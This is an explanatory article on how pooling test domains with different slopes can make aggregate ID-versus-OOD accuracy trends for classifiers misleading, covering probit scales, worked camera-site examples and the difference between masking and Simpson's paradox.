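# How pooling domains with different slopes can make an aggregate accuracy trend misleading

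## What are accuracy trends and pooled test sets?

An accuracy trend is the line that researchers fit through a scatter plot of many machine-learning models, with each model's accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and on unfamiliar data on the vertical axis. The models are usually classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a photograph or an image of tissue, and assign it one label from a fixed list. In many published plots the points lie close to a straight, rising line, and researchers have drawn many conclusions from this pattern. But the unfamiliar data often come from several sources, and a line fitted to the combined scores may not resemble the lines fitted to each source separately.

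### Familiar data, shifted data and domains

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples with correct labels. Researchers hold back some examples from the same source to test it. The share of these it labels correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, where "distribution" means the process that the examples come from. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, also called shifted accuracy, is the share it labels correctly in data from a different distribution. For example, a model trained on scans from three hospitals might get 95% right on other scans from those hospitals and 80% on scans from a fourth.

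A domain is a part of the data with a common source or condition, such as one hospital, camera site, image style or subject area. OOD test sets often contain several domains. A domain's mixture weight is its share of the test set's examples, and pooled accuracy is the model's accuracy over all the examples.

Suppose a shifted test set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 800 from hospital A and 200 from hospital B. A model gets 720 of A's right (90%) and 120 of B's (60%). That makes 840 correct answers out of 1,000, a pooled accuracy of 84%. Weighting each hospital's accuracy by its share of the images gives the same number:

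0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 72% + 12% = 84%

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples, so pooled accuracy always equals the average of the domain accuracies, weighted by mixture weight. The plain average of the two hospitals, 75%, counts both equally. In the pooled figure, a ten-point gain at A adds eight points, while the same gain at B adds two.

### The first lines

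To make the plot, researchers train many models on the same kind of data, test each one on an ID set and an OOD set, draw one point per model and fit a straight line to the points. The practice grew out of a worry that rising scores on image benchmarks might reflect familiarity with the particular test images. By the late 2010s, researchers had spent close to a decade tuning image classifiers against the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a far larger and more varied photo collection). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated this by building new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could.

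Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models, though, hardly changed: the ImageNet leader slipped to third place and the fourth-placed model moved up to first, with the two scoring the same 72.2% after rounding. And the new accuracy followed the old one along a line. For CIFAR-10 it was

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

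and for ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11 and the constant −20.2%.

The multiplier is the slope, the change in OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy across the models in the plot. At 1.69, a model one point better on the old CIFAR-10 test was on average 1.69 points better on the new one. A slope above 1 counted against the worry that the field was memorising its test sets, because memorising should have made the gains on new images shrink as scores rose. The constant is the intercept, the height at which the line would cross the vertical axis. By this formula, a model with 95.9% on the original test should score about 89.4% on the new one, and the actual model with that score got 89.7%.

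The formula is unreliable far from the data. It predicts zero accuracy for a model that scores 43% on the original test, although random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The CIFAR-10 models in the study all scored between 83% and 98%, far above the range where the formula fails.

This is one reason why most later plots use a probit scale. A probit axis plots each accuracy p as Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2, while accuracies below 50% become negative, with 16% at −1. Probit values have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on this scale can't predict an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. The scale also stretches the ends, where a small gain in percentage points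 can mean a large cut in errors. The step from 84% to 97.7% takes up as much room as the step from 50% to 84%. Slopes on such a plot are in probit units, and converting them into percentage points requires knowing where on the line a model sits.

Recht and colleagues also offered a toy model of how a straight probit line might arise. Each image has a single difficulty, each classifier a single skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in test set 1 follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those in test set 2 a bell curve with μ₂ and σ₂, then the probit accuracies on the two sets fall exactly on a line with

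slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)  and  intercept = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Harder images in the second set push the line down. The slope is a ratio of square roots, so it can never be negative. This follows from the assumption that each classifier has a single skill, so one that is better on some images is better on all of them. Recht and colleagues say they do not regard this model as the true explanation, and a real classifier may be better than another on some images and worse on others.

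They also built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate photos, varying how often human annotators had picked the photos as examples of their class. On the set that matched the original test set's pick rates, the models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original. On a set of photos that at least 70% of annotators had picked, it was 3.2 points lower, and on the most frequently picked photos it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets gave a good linear fit between original and new accuracy, but the height of the line depended on which photos were selected, even with the same models, photo source and classes.

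### How widely the lines hold

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether such lines occur only with rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations on many kinds of shift. Several came from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with distribution shifts from real applications, such as satellite imaging or wildlife monitoring.

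R-squared (R²) measures how tight a trend is. It is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy across models that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the models' average OOD accuracy. R² does not measure direction or steepness, so a tight falling line scores as high as a tight rising one. All the numbers below are for fits on the probit scale.

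| Shifted test set | What it contains | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test images | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt ImageNet test images | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from 2016–2018, five world regions | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | Animal photos from 48 camera traps absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | The same photos | 63 | 0.536 |

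Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved its point along the same line. The effect of pretraining, or first training a model on another large dataset, was less predictable. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW-WILDS, models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the task fell on the existing line, but on iWildCam-WILDS they formed a separate line. An accuracy trend therefore depends on both the pair of test sets and the collection of models.

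Two of these entries use a score other than pooled accuracy on the vertical axis. For iWildCam-WILDS, the score is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines how many of the animals the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. Macro F1 then averages over species with equal weight, so a species with ten photos counts as much as one with thousands, and the weighted-average rule for accuracy does not apply. For FMoW-WILDS, Miller and colleagues describe the score in their main text as accuracy in the worst-performing region, generally Africa. They also fitted lines to average accuracy over the whole set, and R² was at least 0.98 either way. Worst-region accuracy is close to the score of a single domain, so here, at least, accuracy on a hard domain rose in step with accuracy on the pool.

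Some shifts gave no tight line. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to detect tumour tissue in small image patches, with training data from three hospitals and an OOD test set from another. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, and R² was 0.40. Training each model ten times and averaging the results gave an R² of 0.39, so luck in individual training runs doesn't explain the scatter. Altering the colours of the training images to imitate differences in how hospitals stain slides raised R² to 0.77. All the OOD patches come from ten slides at one hospital, so the scatter can't come from mixing hospitals in the test set. Miller and colleagues suspect that the similarity of patches from the same slide contributes to it.

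Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with ordinary Gaussian noise added, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the images. This agrees with their theorem for simplified Gaussian data, in which a straight probit line appears under some shifts but not others.

### Two conclusions from a rising line

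Researchers now call the common pattern, a straight, rising and tight trend, "accuracy on the line". People usually draw two conclusions from it.

One conclusion drawn from such a trend is that the model with better ID accuracy will also be better under shift. This is useful because ID data are easy to get, while data from next year's hospitals or cameras may not exist yet. Miller and colleagues say that if the shifts that matter follow such a trend, then selecting the best model for them reduces to selecting the best model on the ID test set. They add that more research is needed on how far this extends, and they do not think the field should work only on ID performance. Versions of the same reasoning are still used for language models. For instance, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which ID loss (a measure of prediction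 error, used there in place of accuracy) predicted OOD loss better than geometric properties of the models' internal representations did.

The other conclusion drawn from the trend is that spurious features do little harm in practice. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, or that predicts the opposite label elsewhere. If most of the bobcats in a training set appear in daylight, a classifier can raise its ID accuracy by treating daylight as a sign of bobcats, but it will then do poorly on pictures taken at night. The argument is that if this were common, models that gained ID accuracy would tend to lose OOD accuracy and the trend would slope downward, whereas it slopes upward in many benchmarks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this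 as a frequent interpretation of the trend and disputes it. Miller and colleagues do not include it among the implications they list.

When the vertical axis is pooled accuracy, the evidence for both conclusions is about the pool, but people apply them to its parts, such as the night-time photographs or the one hospital where a doctor will use the model. Suppose a second model has higher ID accuracy than the first and scores 95% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. Its pooled accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, against 84% for the first model, so the line on the plot rises even though the second model is ten points worse at hospital B. Salaudeen and colleagues report subsets of standard benchmarks where, as at hospital B, models with higher ID accuracy do worse. How much, then, can we infer from a pooled line about each domain in the pool?

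## How do the separate domains' lines combine into the pooled line?

Pooled accuracy is an average of the domains' accuracies, weighted by mixture weight, so on plain accuracy axes the pooled line's slope and intercept are the averages of the domains' slopes and intercepts, with the same weights, and on the probit scale the domains' lines usually combine into a curve. That curve is often so gentle that it looks straight.

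### Straight lines on plain axes

Write x for a model's ID accuracy and w₁, w₂ and so on for the mixture weights, which add up to 1. Suppose that a model with ID accuracy x has OOD accuracy a₁ + b₁x in domain 1, a₂ + b₂x in domain 2, and so on. Weighting these accuracies and collecting the terms with and without x gives

pooled accuracy = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …) × x

The first bracket is the pooled intercept and the second is the pooled slope.

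Suppose a shifted test set has 1,000 animal photos from three camera sites: 600 from a meadow, 300 from a riverbank and 100 from a forest. The models in the plot have ID accuracies between 70% and 90%. Models with higher ID accuracy are also more accurate on the meadow and riverbank photos, but less accurate on the forest photos.

| Site | Weight | Line | Accuracy at 70% ID | Accuracy at 90% ID |
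|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 0.6 | −0.10 + 1.05x | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Riverbank | 0.3 | 0.10 + 0.80x | 66.0% | 82.0% |
| Forest | 0.1 | 1.05 − 0.60x | 63.0% | 51.0% |
| Pool | 1.0 | 0.075 + 0.81x | 64.2% | 80.4% |

The pooled slope is 0.6 × 1.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.81. Counting photos gives the same result. Compared with the 70% model, the 90% model gets 126 more meadow photos right, 48 more riverbank photos and 12 fewer forest photos, for a net gain of 162 out of 1,000. Pooled accuracy therefore rises 16.2 points while forest accuracy falls 12 points. This is an example of masking, in which the pooled trend rises while the trend in at least one domain falls.

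(The intercepts aren't accuracies that any model could have. The forest line reaches 105% at x = 0, and the lines describe only the range in which the models lie.)

How large would the forest's share have to be before the pooled line stopped rising? Keep the meadow and the riverbank in their ratio of 2 to 1. Together they have a slope of (2 × 1.05 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.967. If the forest has weight w, the pooled slope is

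(1 − w) × 0.967 − w × 0.60

and this is zero when w = 0.967 / (0.967 + 0.60), or about 62%. In general, the sign-change weight is the slope of the rest divided by the sum of that slope and the steepness of the fall. At a weight of 62%, every model in the plot would have a pooled accuracy of about 63.5%, whatever its ID accuracy. Below it, the pooled line rises even though the forest line falls at the same rate as before.

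A small domain may be unable to reverse the pooled trend, because its accuracy can't fall below zero. With 10% of the photos, the forest would need a slope of −8.7 to cancel the other two sites. At that slope, its accuracy would fall from 63% to zero after about seven points of ID improvement. Even if the best model got every forest photo wrong, pooled accuracy would lose only 6.3 points from the forest and gain 17.4 from the other sites. A pooled line can therefore rise steeply across a wide range of models even if the best model gets every photo wrong in a domain that makes up a tenth of the test set.

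The pooled slope must lie between the smallest and largest domain slopes. A pooled slope of 0.81 means at least one domain has a slope of 0.81 or more, and a rising pooled line means at least one domain rises. So the pooled line can't rise while every domain falls, a pattern called Simpson's paradox.

### Fits to scattered points

Real models don't sit exactly on lines, so researchers estimate the slope, usually by least squares. This method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The averaging rule still holds exactly, however scattered the points are. With x̄ as the mean ID accuracy of the models, and y as a model's OOD accuracy in some domain, the fitted slope is

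b = Σ (x − x̄) y / Σ (x − x̄)²

where the sums run over the models. The denominator contains only ID accuracies, and these are the same for every domain because the same models appear in each. The numerator is a sum of OOD accuracies, each multiplied by a number that again depends only on ID accuracies. If we replace y by the weighted average over domains, the whole expression becomes the weighted average of the domain slopes. The fitted intercept is the mean OOD accuracy minus b times x̄, so it averages in the same way.

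Here are three models with scattered results at the three sites.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% | | |
| Meadow | 62.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Riverbank | 67.0% | 72.0% | 83.0% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Forest | 65.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% | −0.60 | 0.75 |
| Pool | 64.1% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 0.81 | 0.9995 |

The slopes are the same as before and average to 0.81. The pool's R², however, is higher than any single site's, because Model 2 does unusually well in the meadow and unusually badly at the other two sites, and these deviations nearly cancel.

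I chose these numbers to cancel neatly.

With real data the cancelling is less exact, but some of it happens in any pool whose domains have separate sources of scatter. The pooled trend can therefore be tight even when ID accuracy predicts accuracy in each domain poorly or not at all. Suppose a test set holds photos from twenty sites in equal shares, and the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. The slope is 0.8 at nineteen sites and zero at the twentieth. At every site, the models scatter around that site's line with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other sites. The R² is 0.39 at each of the nineteen sites and 0 at the twentieth. Averaging over the twenty sites shrinks the scatter by a factor of √20, to 1.1 points, and the pooled line has an R² of 0.92.

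Pooling doesn't cancel scatter that the domains share. If some models do better than expected from their ID accuracy in every domain, perhaps because of how their developers trained them, all of that variation remains in the pooled results.

The exact rule for slopes requires the same models in every domain, the same ID accuracy on the horizontal axis, and equal weight for each model in every fit. Dropping a model as an outlier in only one domain would break the rule, as would replacing pooled accuracy with macro F1 or worst-region accuracy, the metrics used in two of the benchmarks that Miller and colleagues studied. The direction of the fit also matters. Salaudeen and colleagues define a straight-line relation with the multiplier on OOD accuracy instead of ID accuracy. That multiplier is the inverse of a slope, and inverse slopes don't average with the mixture weights.

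### What the pooled line leaves open

A pooled line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, while three domains have three intercepts and three slopes. Even if we know the pooled line and the domain weights, four of those six numbers can vary freely, as long as accuracies stay between 0% and 100%. Each row below gives the accuracies of the 70% model and the 90% model at the three sites.

| Case | Meadow (600 photos) | Riverbank (300) | Forest (100) | Pool |
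|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest falls | 63.5% → 84.5% | 66% → 82% | 63% → 51% | 64.2% → 80.4% |
| Riverbank falls | 58% → 86% | 74% → 68% | 72% → 84% | 64.2% → 80.4% |
| No site falls | 64.2% → 80.4% | 64.2% → 80.4% | 64.2% → 80.4% | 64.2% → 80.4% |

All three cases have the pooled line 0.075 + 0.81x, but the better choice for the riverbank is the 90% model in two of them and the 70% model in the other. Knowing the accuracy at each site would help to tell the cases apart. Plotting more models or using a larger test set wouldn't, because either would only make the estimate of the same pooled line more precise.

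### Checking the remainder

If one part of the pool has a known slope, the averaging rule gives the slope of everything else. With b for the pooled slope, b_sub for the slope of the part, w for its weight and b_rest for the slope of the remainder,

b_rest = (b − w × b_sub) / (1 − w)

In the camera example, the forest's slope of −0.60 and weight of 0.1 leave a slope of (0.81 + 0.06) / 0.9 = 0.967 for the other two sites combined, as before. The formula is most useful for checking whether reports of large hidden subsets are plausible. If someone reports that 75% of a test set has a slope of −0.2 while the full set has a slope of +0.5, the remaining quarter must have a slope of (0.5 + 0.15) / 0.25 = 2.6. If the models span 20 points of ID accuracy, their accuracy on that quarter has to rise by 52 points, which is a large rise but a possible one. If they span 40 points, it has to rise by 104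 points, which is impossible, so either the report contains an error or the relation isn't linear over that range.

Published results often give correlations instead of slopes. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line and in which direction, from −1 to 1, but not how steep the line is. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the OOD accuracies and divided by that of the ID accuracies. Since the ID accuracies are the same throughout, they drop out of the averaging rule, which leaves

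r × s = w × r_sub × s_sub + (1 − w) × r_rest × s_rest

where r is a correlation and s the standard deviation of the models' OOD accuracies, for the pool, the part and the remainder. A part of the data on which all models score about the same has a small s, and it barely affects the pooled correlation even if its weight is large.

Salaudeen and colleagues report a chest X-ray case that fits this form. Their models sort X-rays into those with a medical finding and those without, and the OOD set has 71,433 examples. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.86 on the full set. On a subset of 55,000 examples, 77% of the total, it is −0.60. An algorithm picked the subset example by example to make the correlation low, so it isn't a ready-made domain like a hospital, but the formula applies to any split. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the spread of the models' accuracies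 on the other 16,433 examples must be at least

(0.86 × s + 0.77 × 0.60 × s_sub) / 0.23 = 3.7 × s + 2.0 × s_sub

If the models' accuracies on the full set had a standard deviation of 2 points, their accuracies on the remainder would need a standard deviation of at least 7.5 points plus twice the standard deviation on the subset. This is approximate, because Salaudeen and colleagues computed their correlations on the probit scale. Such a spread is possible, but it means that the rising trend on the full set depends on fewer than a quarter of the X-rays, on which the models differ far more than they do overall. The correlation of −0.60 comes without a slope, so the line could fall steeply or be nearly flat.

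### Why straight probit lines make a curved pool

Most published trends use probit axes, and there the averaging rule fails. A model's number of correct answers still adds up across domains, but its probit values don't. Let z be a model's ID accuracy on the probit scale, and suppose each domain has a straight probit line with intercept c and slope m. The accuracy in domain 1 is then Φ(c₁ + m₁z), where Φ turns a probit value back into an accuracy. The pooled value on the vertical axis is

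t = Φ⁻¹( w₁Φ(c₁ + m₁z) + w₂Φ(c₂ + m₂z) + … )

We have to convert each domain's value into an accuracy, average the accuracies and convert the result back. Because Φ is S-shaped, this isn't the same as averaging the lines, and t generally isn't a straight line in z.

Suppose two domains have equal weights, intercepts of zero, and slopes of 1.2 and 0.4. The table also shows the average of their two lines, which would be the pooled line if probit values could be averaged.

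| ID accuracy | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID probit value z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Steep domain, 1.2z | 0 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Flat domain, 0.4z | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Average of the lines, 0.8z | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Pooled value t | 0 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

At z = 2, for instance, the accuracies are 99.2% and 78.8%. Their average is 89.0%, which has a probit value of 1.23. The pooled curve starts with the average slope and then flattens.

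Differentiating both sides of the pooled formula gives its slope at any point:

local slope = ( w₁m₁φ(t₁) + w₂m₂φ(t₂) + … ) / φ(t)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the domains' probit values, and φ is the height of the bell curve, which is greatest at zero (an accuracy of 50%) and tiny at the extremes. A domain's influence therefore depends on its accuracy as well as its weight. A domain near 50% has a large influence because a small shift in its probit value changes many answers, while a domain near 100% has almost none because it has hardly any errors left. In the example, the local slope is 0.80 at z = 0, 0.63 at z = 1, 0.38 at z = 2 and 0.34 at z = 3.

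Further out, the pooled slope gradually rises again towards 0.40, the slope of the flat domain. If all slopes are positive, the pooled slope always approaches the smallest one in the tails. At very high ID accuracy, the steep domain has practically no errors, so almost every error in the pool comes from the flat one. At very low ID accuracy, almost all the correct answers come from the flat domain.

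The pooled line can bend even when the domains' slopes are equal. If two domains both have a slope of 1 but intercepts of +1 and −1, so that one is easier than the other, the pooled values at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.64, 1.41 and 2.28. The local slope at z = 0 is only 0.61. On probit axes, a difference in difficulty is enough to make the pooled slope lower than every domain's slope, which can't happen on plain axes. This pooled line gets steeper towards high accuracy, the opposite of the bend in the other example. In a test set with both unequal slopes and unequal difficulty, the two bends can partly offset each other.

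The sign of the local slope is easier to reason about, because every factor in the formula except the domain slopes is positive. If accuracy rises in every domain, pooled accuracy rises too. If it falls in one domain, the weight at which the pooled slope changes sign depends on the models' ID accuracy. For example, if 70% of a test set has a probit slope of 1 and the other 30% has a slope of −0.5, both with an intercept of zero, pooled accuracy rises from 50% to about 73% as ID accuracy goes from 50% to 97.9%. Beyond that it falls towards 70%, because the models have almost no errors left to correct in the larger domain but are still losing correct answers in the smaller one. A plot of models with ID accuracies between 50% and 95% would show only the rise.

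### Why the bend is easy to miss

In the example with slopes of 1.2 and 0.4, the pooled probit curve is less than half as steep at z = 2 as at z = 0, but few plots cover that whole range evenly. Suppose the models' ID accuracies lie between 70% and 90% (0.52 to 1.28 on the probit axis). A straight line between the ends of this range has a slope of 0.65, and the true curve rises only 0.6 percentage points above it near the middle. With a test set of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a single model's accuracy is about ±1 point, so the bend is smaller than the uncertainty in each point. If the models were spread evenly along this part of the probit axis with no scatter, a fitted line would have an R² of 0.998.

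The error grows outside that range. At an ID accuracy of 99%, the extended line predicts a pooled accuracy of 94.3%, but the actual value is 91.1%, so a model there would make more than 1.5 times as many mistakes as predicted. A straight fit within the range of the models is little evidence that the line holds beyond it or that the domains have similar slopes.

A clearly curved trend is more of a warning sign. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports moon-shaped accuracy trends on data with a spurious correlation, whereas others had found straight ones.

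### A model in which no domain can fall

The skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues gives a reason for expecting straight probit lines within a domain. A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ). This is the chance that s − τ plus a random number from a standard bell curve comes out above zero. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the total is a sum of two bell-curve variables, and so it follows a bell curve too. Its mean is s − μ and its variance is σ² + 1. The accuracy on the whole set is therefore

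Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

and its probit value is a straight-line function of s. Two test sets give two such functions of the same skill, and eliminating s gives a straight line between the two probit values.

Suppose the OOD set contains several domains, each with its own bell curve of difficulties. Each domain has a straight line whose slope depends on how widely its difficulties vary. If the ID difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, for example, a slope of 1.2 corresponds to a domain with a standard deviation of 0.62, and a slope of 0.4 to one with 3.4. The difficulties in a mixture of these domains don't follow a single bell curve, so the argument for a straight line no longer applies, and the pooled trend bends as in the table above. Miller and colleagues prove that the probit line is also straight in a different setting, where the two classes are clouds of points in a space with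 many dimensions. The shift multiplies the separation between the clouds by one positive factor and their width by another, and the probit slope is the ratio of the two factors. Pooling domains with different ratios would again produce a curve.

Neither model allows a domain's accuracy trend to fall. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for the skill-and-difficulty model. As the overall accuracy of trained models rises, so does the share of them that get any single image right, because more skill raises Φ(s − τ) for every τ. A test set's accuracy is the average of these single-image accuracies, so each image acts as its own domain with a very small weight. No selection or weighting of images can therefore produce a falling trend.

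Kaplun and colleagues find some real images that nearly all models get right, some that nearly all get wrong, some whose accuracy closely tracks overall accuracy, and some on which better models do worse over part of the range. One photo of corn on the cob looks like a honeycomb at low resolution, and weaker models classify it as one. Models in the middle of the range no longer make that mistake but don't yet identify the corn.

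They also collected such images into a test set. They started with the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only those that a strong pretrained model classified correctly, to filter out wrong labels. From each class they then took the 100 images on which a standard network's accuracy had dropped the most as its overall accuracy rose. As models improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the resulting 1,000 images fell by about 20 points, a slope of about −1. Some fall was inevitable for the network used to select the images, but accuracy also fell for a network of a different design. For models pretrained on other data, accuracy on these images rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy.

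If a tenth of the images in a test set had a slope of −1 and the rest had a slope of 1, the pooled slope would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The pooled line would still rise and might fit the skill-and-difficulty model well, even though a tenth of the images behave in a way that is impossible under that model.

### Broken lines and overlapping mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, tested how much one can conclude from a good probit fit. They fitted three kinds of trend to the accuracies of 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had evaluated on the original and rebuilt test sets.

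| Fit to the 66 models | R² |
|---|---|
| One straight line on plain axes | 0.988 |
| One straight line on probit axes | 0.998 |
| Two joined straight pieces on plain axes | 0.997 |

The probit line fit clearly better than the single plain line, with a largest error of 1 point against 4.4. But a broken line with its break at the sixth-least-accurate model fit almost as well as the probit line, and their R² values differed by only 0.0004. Mania and Sra think a good two-piece fit is probably more common than a good probit line, though they leave the question open. A mixture of domains would also produce a gentle bend like this, so a high R² on probit axes isn't evidence that a single bell curve of difficulties lies behind the data.

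Mania and Sra explain the lines by the overlap between models' mistakes. They assume that a weaker model rarely gets an image right that a stronger model gets wrong. If this never happens, the stronger model gets the same images right as the weaker model, plus some extra ones. As long as the stronger model is also stronger on the OOD set, the slope between the two models is the extra images' share of the OOD set divided by their share of the ID set. The points lie close to a line if this ratio is similar for all pairs of neighbouring models. Mania and Sra show that if the shares change by at most 20% between the two test sets, a model with 60% ID accuracy can be at most 4 points away from the line between models with 40% and 80%.

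When the shares change a lot between the ID and OOD sets, the models no longer fall on one line. In one of their examples, three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The images that the second model adds make up 10% of the ID set and 40% of the OOD set. Those that the third adds make up 10% of the ID set and none of the OOD set. OOD accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 90% and stays there, so the slope is 4 between the first two models and zero between the last two.

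If models were perfectly ordered on the OOD set, no domain in it could lose accuracy as models improved, because a stronger model would get right every image that a weaker one did. Real models are only roughly ordered. On the original ImageNet images, Mania and Sra found that the weaker model of a pair was right where the stronger was wrong on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three-quarters of pairs. They read this as a sign of strong order. It is strong enough to explain the pooled line, but a single domain's accuracy can still fall substantially. In the camera example, the 90% model gets 12 fewer of the forest's 100 photos right than the 70% model does, a loss equal to 1.2% of the pool. If photos that only the weaker model got right made up 5% of the pool and all came from the forest, accuracy there could fall by as much as 50 points. In practice such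 photos would probably be spread over several sites, and models may agree more on ImageNet's unshifted images than they do elsewhere. But even models that make very similar mistakes overall can differ enough to reverse their order in a domain that makes up a tenth of the pool.

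## Is a misleading pooled trend a case of Simpson's paradox?

A misleading pooled trend usually isn't a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a whole population shows one trend and every one of its parts shows the opposite. When all the models answer the same test examples, a pooled accuracy trend can't reverse this way on plain axes, but it can rise while accuracy falls in one or more domains, masking the decline. A true reversal is possible if researchers test the models on different mixtures of domains, or if they fit one line through separate points for each domain.

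### What the paradox is

Blyth (1972), who gave the paradox its name, stated it in terms of probabilities. An outcome can be less likely overall with a factor B than without it, even though it is at least as likely with B as without it both among people who have a property C and among people who lack C. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives an example with 80 patients, half of whom took a drug. The table shows how many recovered.

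| | Took the drug | Took no drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Among both men and women, patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't, but overall they recovered more often. Men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and they made up three-quarters of the patients who took it but only a quarter of those who didn't. Each overall rate is an average of the men's and women's rates weighted by these shares, so the men's higher rate counts for more in the drug group.

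Pearl reports that others described the paradox before Simpson. Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that vanish when groups are combined, and Cohen and Nagel described a full reversal in 1934. In the example in Simpson's *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951), treated patients survive more often than untreated ones among both males and females, but the association vanishes in the combined population, where half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive.

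The best-known real case of Simpson's paradox is in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975), which examined 12,763 applications to the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. But of the 85 departments that Bickel and colleagues could compare, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six had admitted significantly fewer men. Women had tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering.

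Berkeley's graduate admissions data show only a partial reversal. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* lists the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Women had the higher admission rate in all but two of them, where men led by 37% to 34% and 28% to 24%. People often use "Simpson's paradox" for any surprising difference between a total and its parts, which is why a masked accuracy trend looks like an example.

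### Masking is a different problem

Simpson's own paper distinguishes a pooled trend that hides differing subgroup trends from the paradox now named after him. He cites an example from a statistics textbook by Maurice Kendall, in which two attributes are positively associated in one part of a population and negatively associated in the rest, so they may look unrelated in the whole. He then offers "a more curious case", in which both parts agree with each other but the total disagrees with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) makes the same distinction. It says the paradox's distinctive feature is that the relationship reverses in all of the subpopulations, and it warns against confusing this with an effect that merely differs between subpopulations.

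A masked accuracy trend is closer to Kendall's example. In the camera example from the previous section, the pooled line was consistent with the trends in the meadow and the riverbank and was wrong only for the forest.

Reversal and masking also undermine different inferences. With reversal, something true of every part may be false of the whole. People find this hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey in which only 12% of university students recognised that higher success rates in both subgroups do not determine which combined rate is higher. Inferring from the parts to the whole is valid, however, for accuracy on a shared test set. Masking affects the inference from the whole to a part, which people make when they use a pooled trend to choose a model for one particular hospital. The trend may be true of the pooled data but false for that hospital.

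### Why fixed weights rule out reversal

Take two models and a test set with any number of domains. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the mixture weights, a₁, a₂ and so on for the first model's accuracies in the domains, and a₁′, a₂′ and so on for the second model's. Both models answer the same examples, so both pooled accuracies use the same weights. Subtracting one from the other gives

pooled′ − pooled = w₁(a₁′ − a₁) + w₂(a₂′ − a₂) + …

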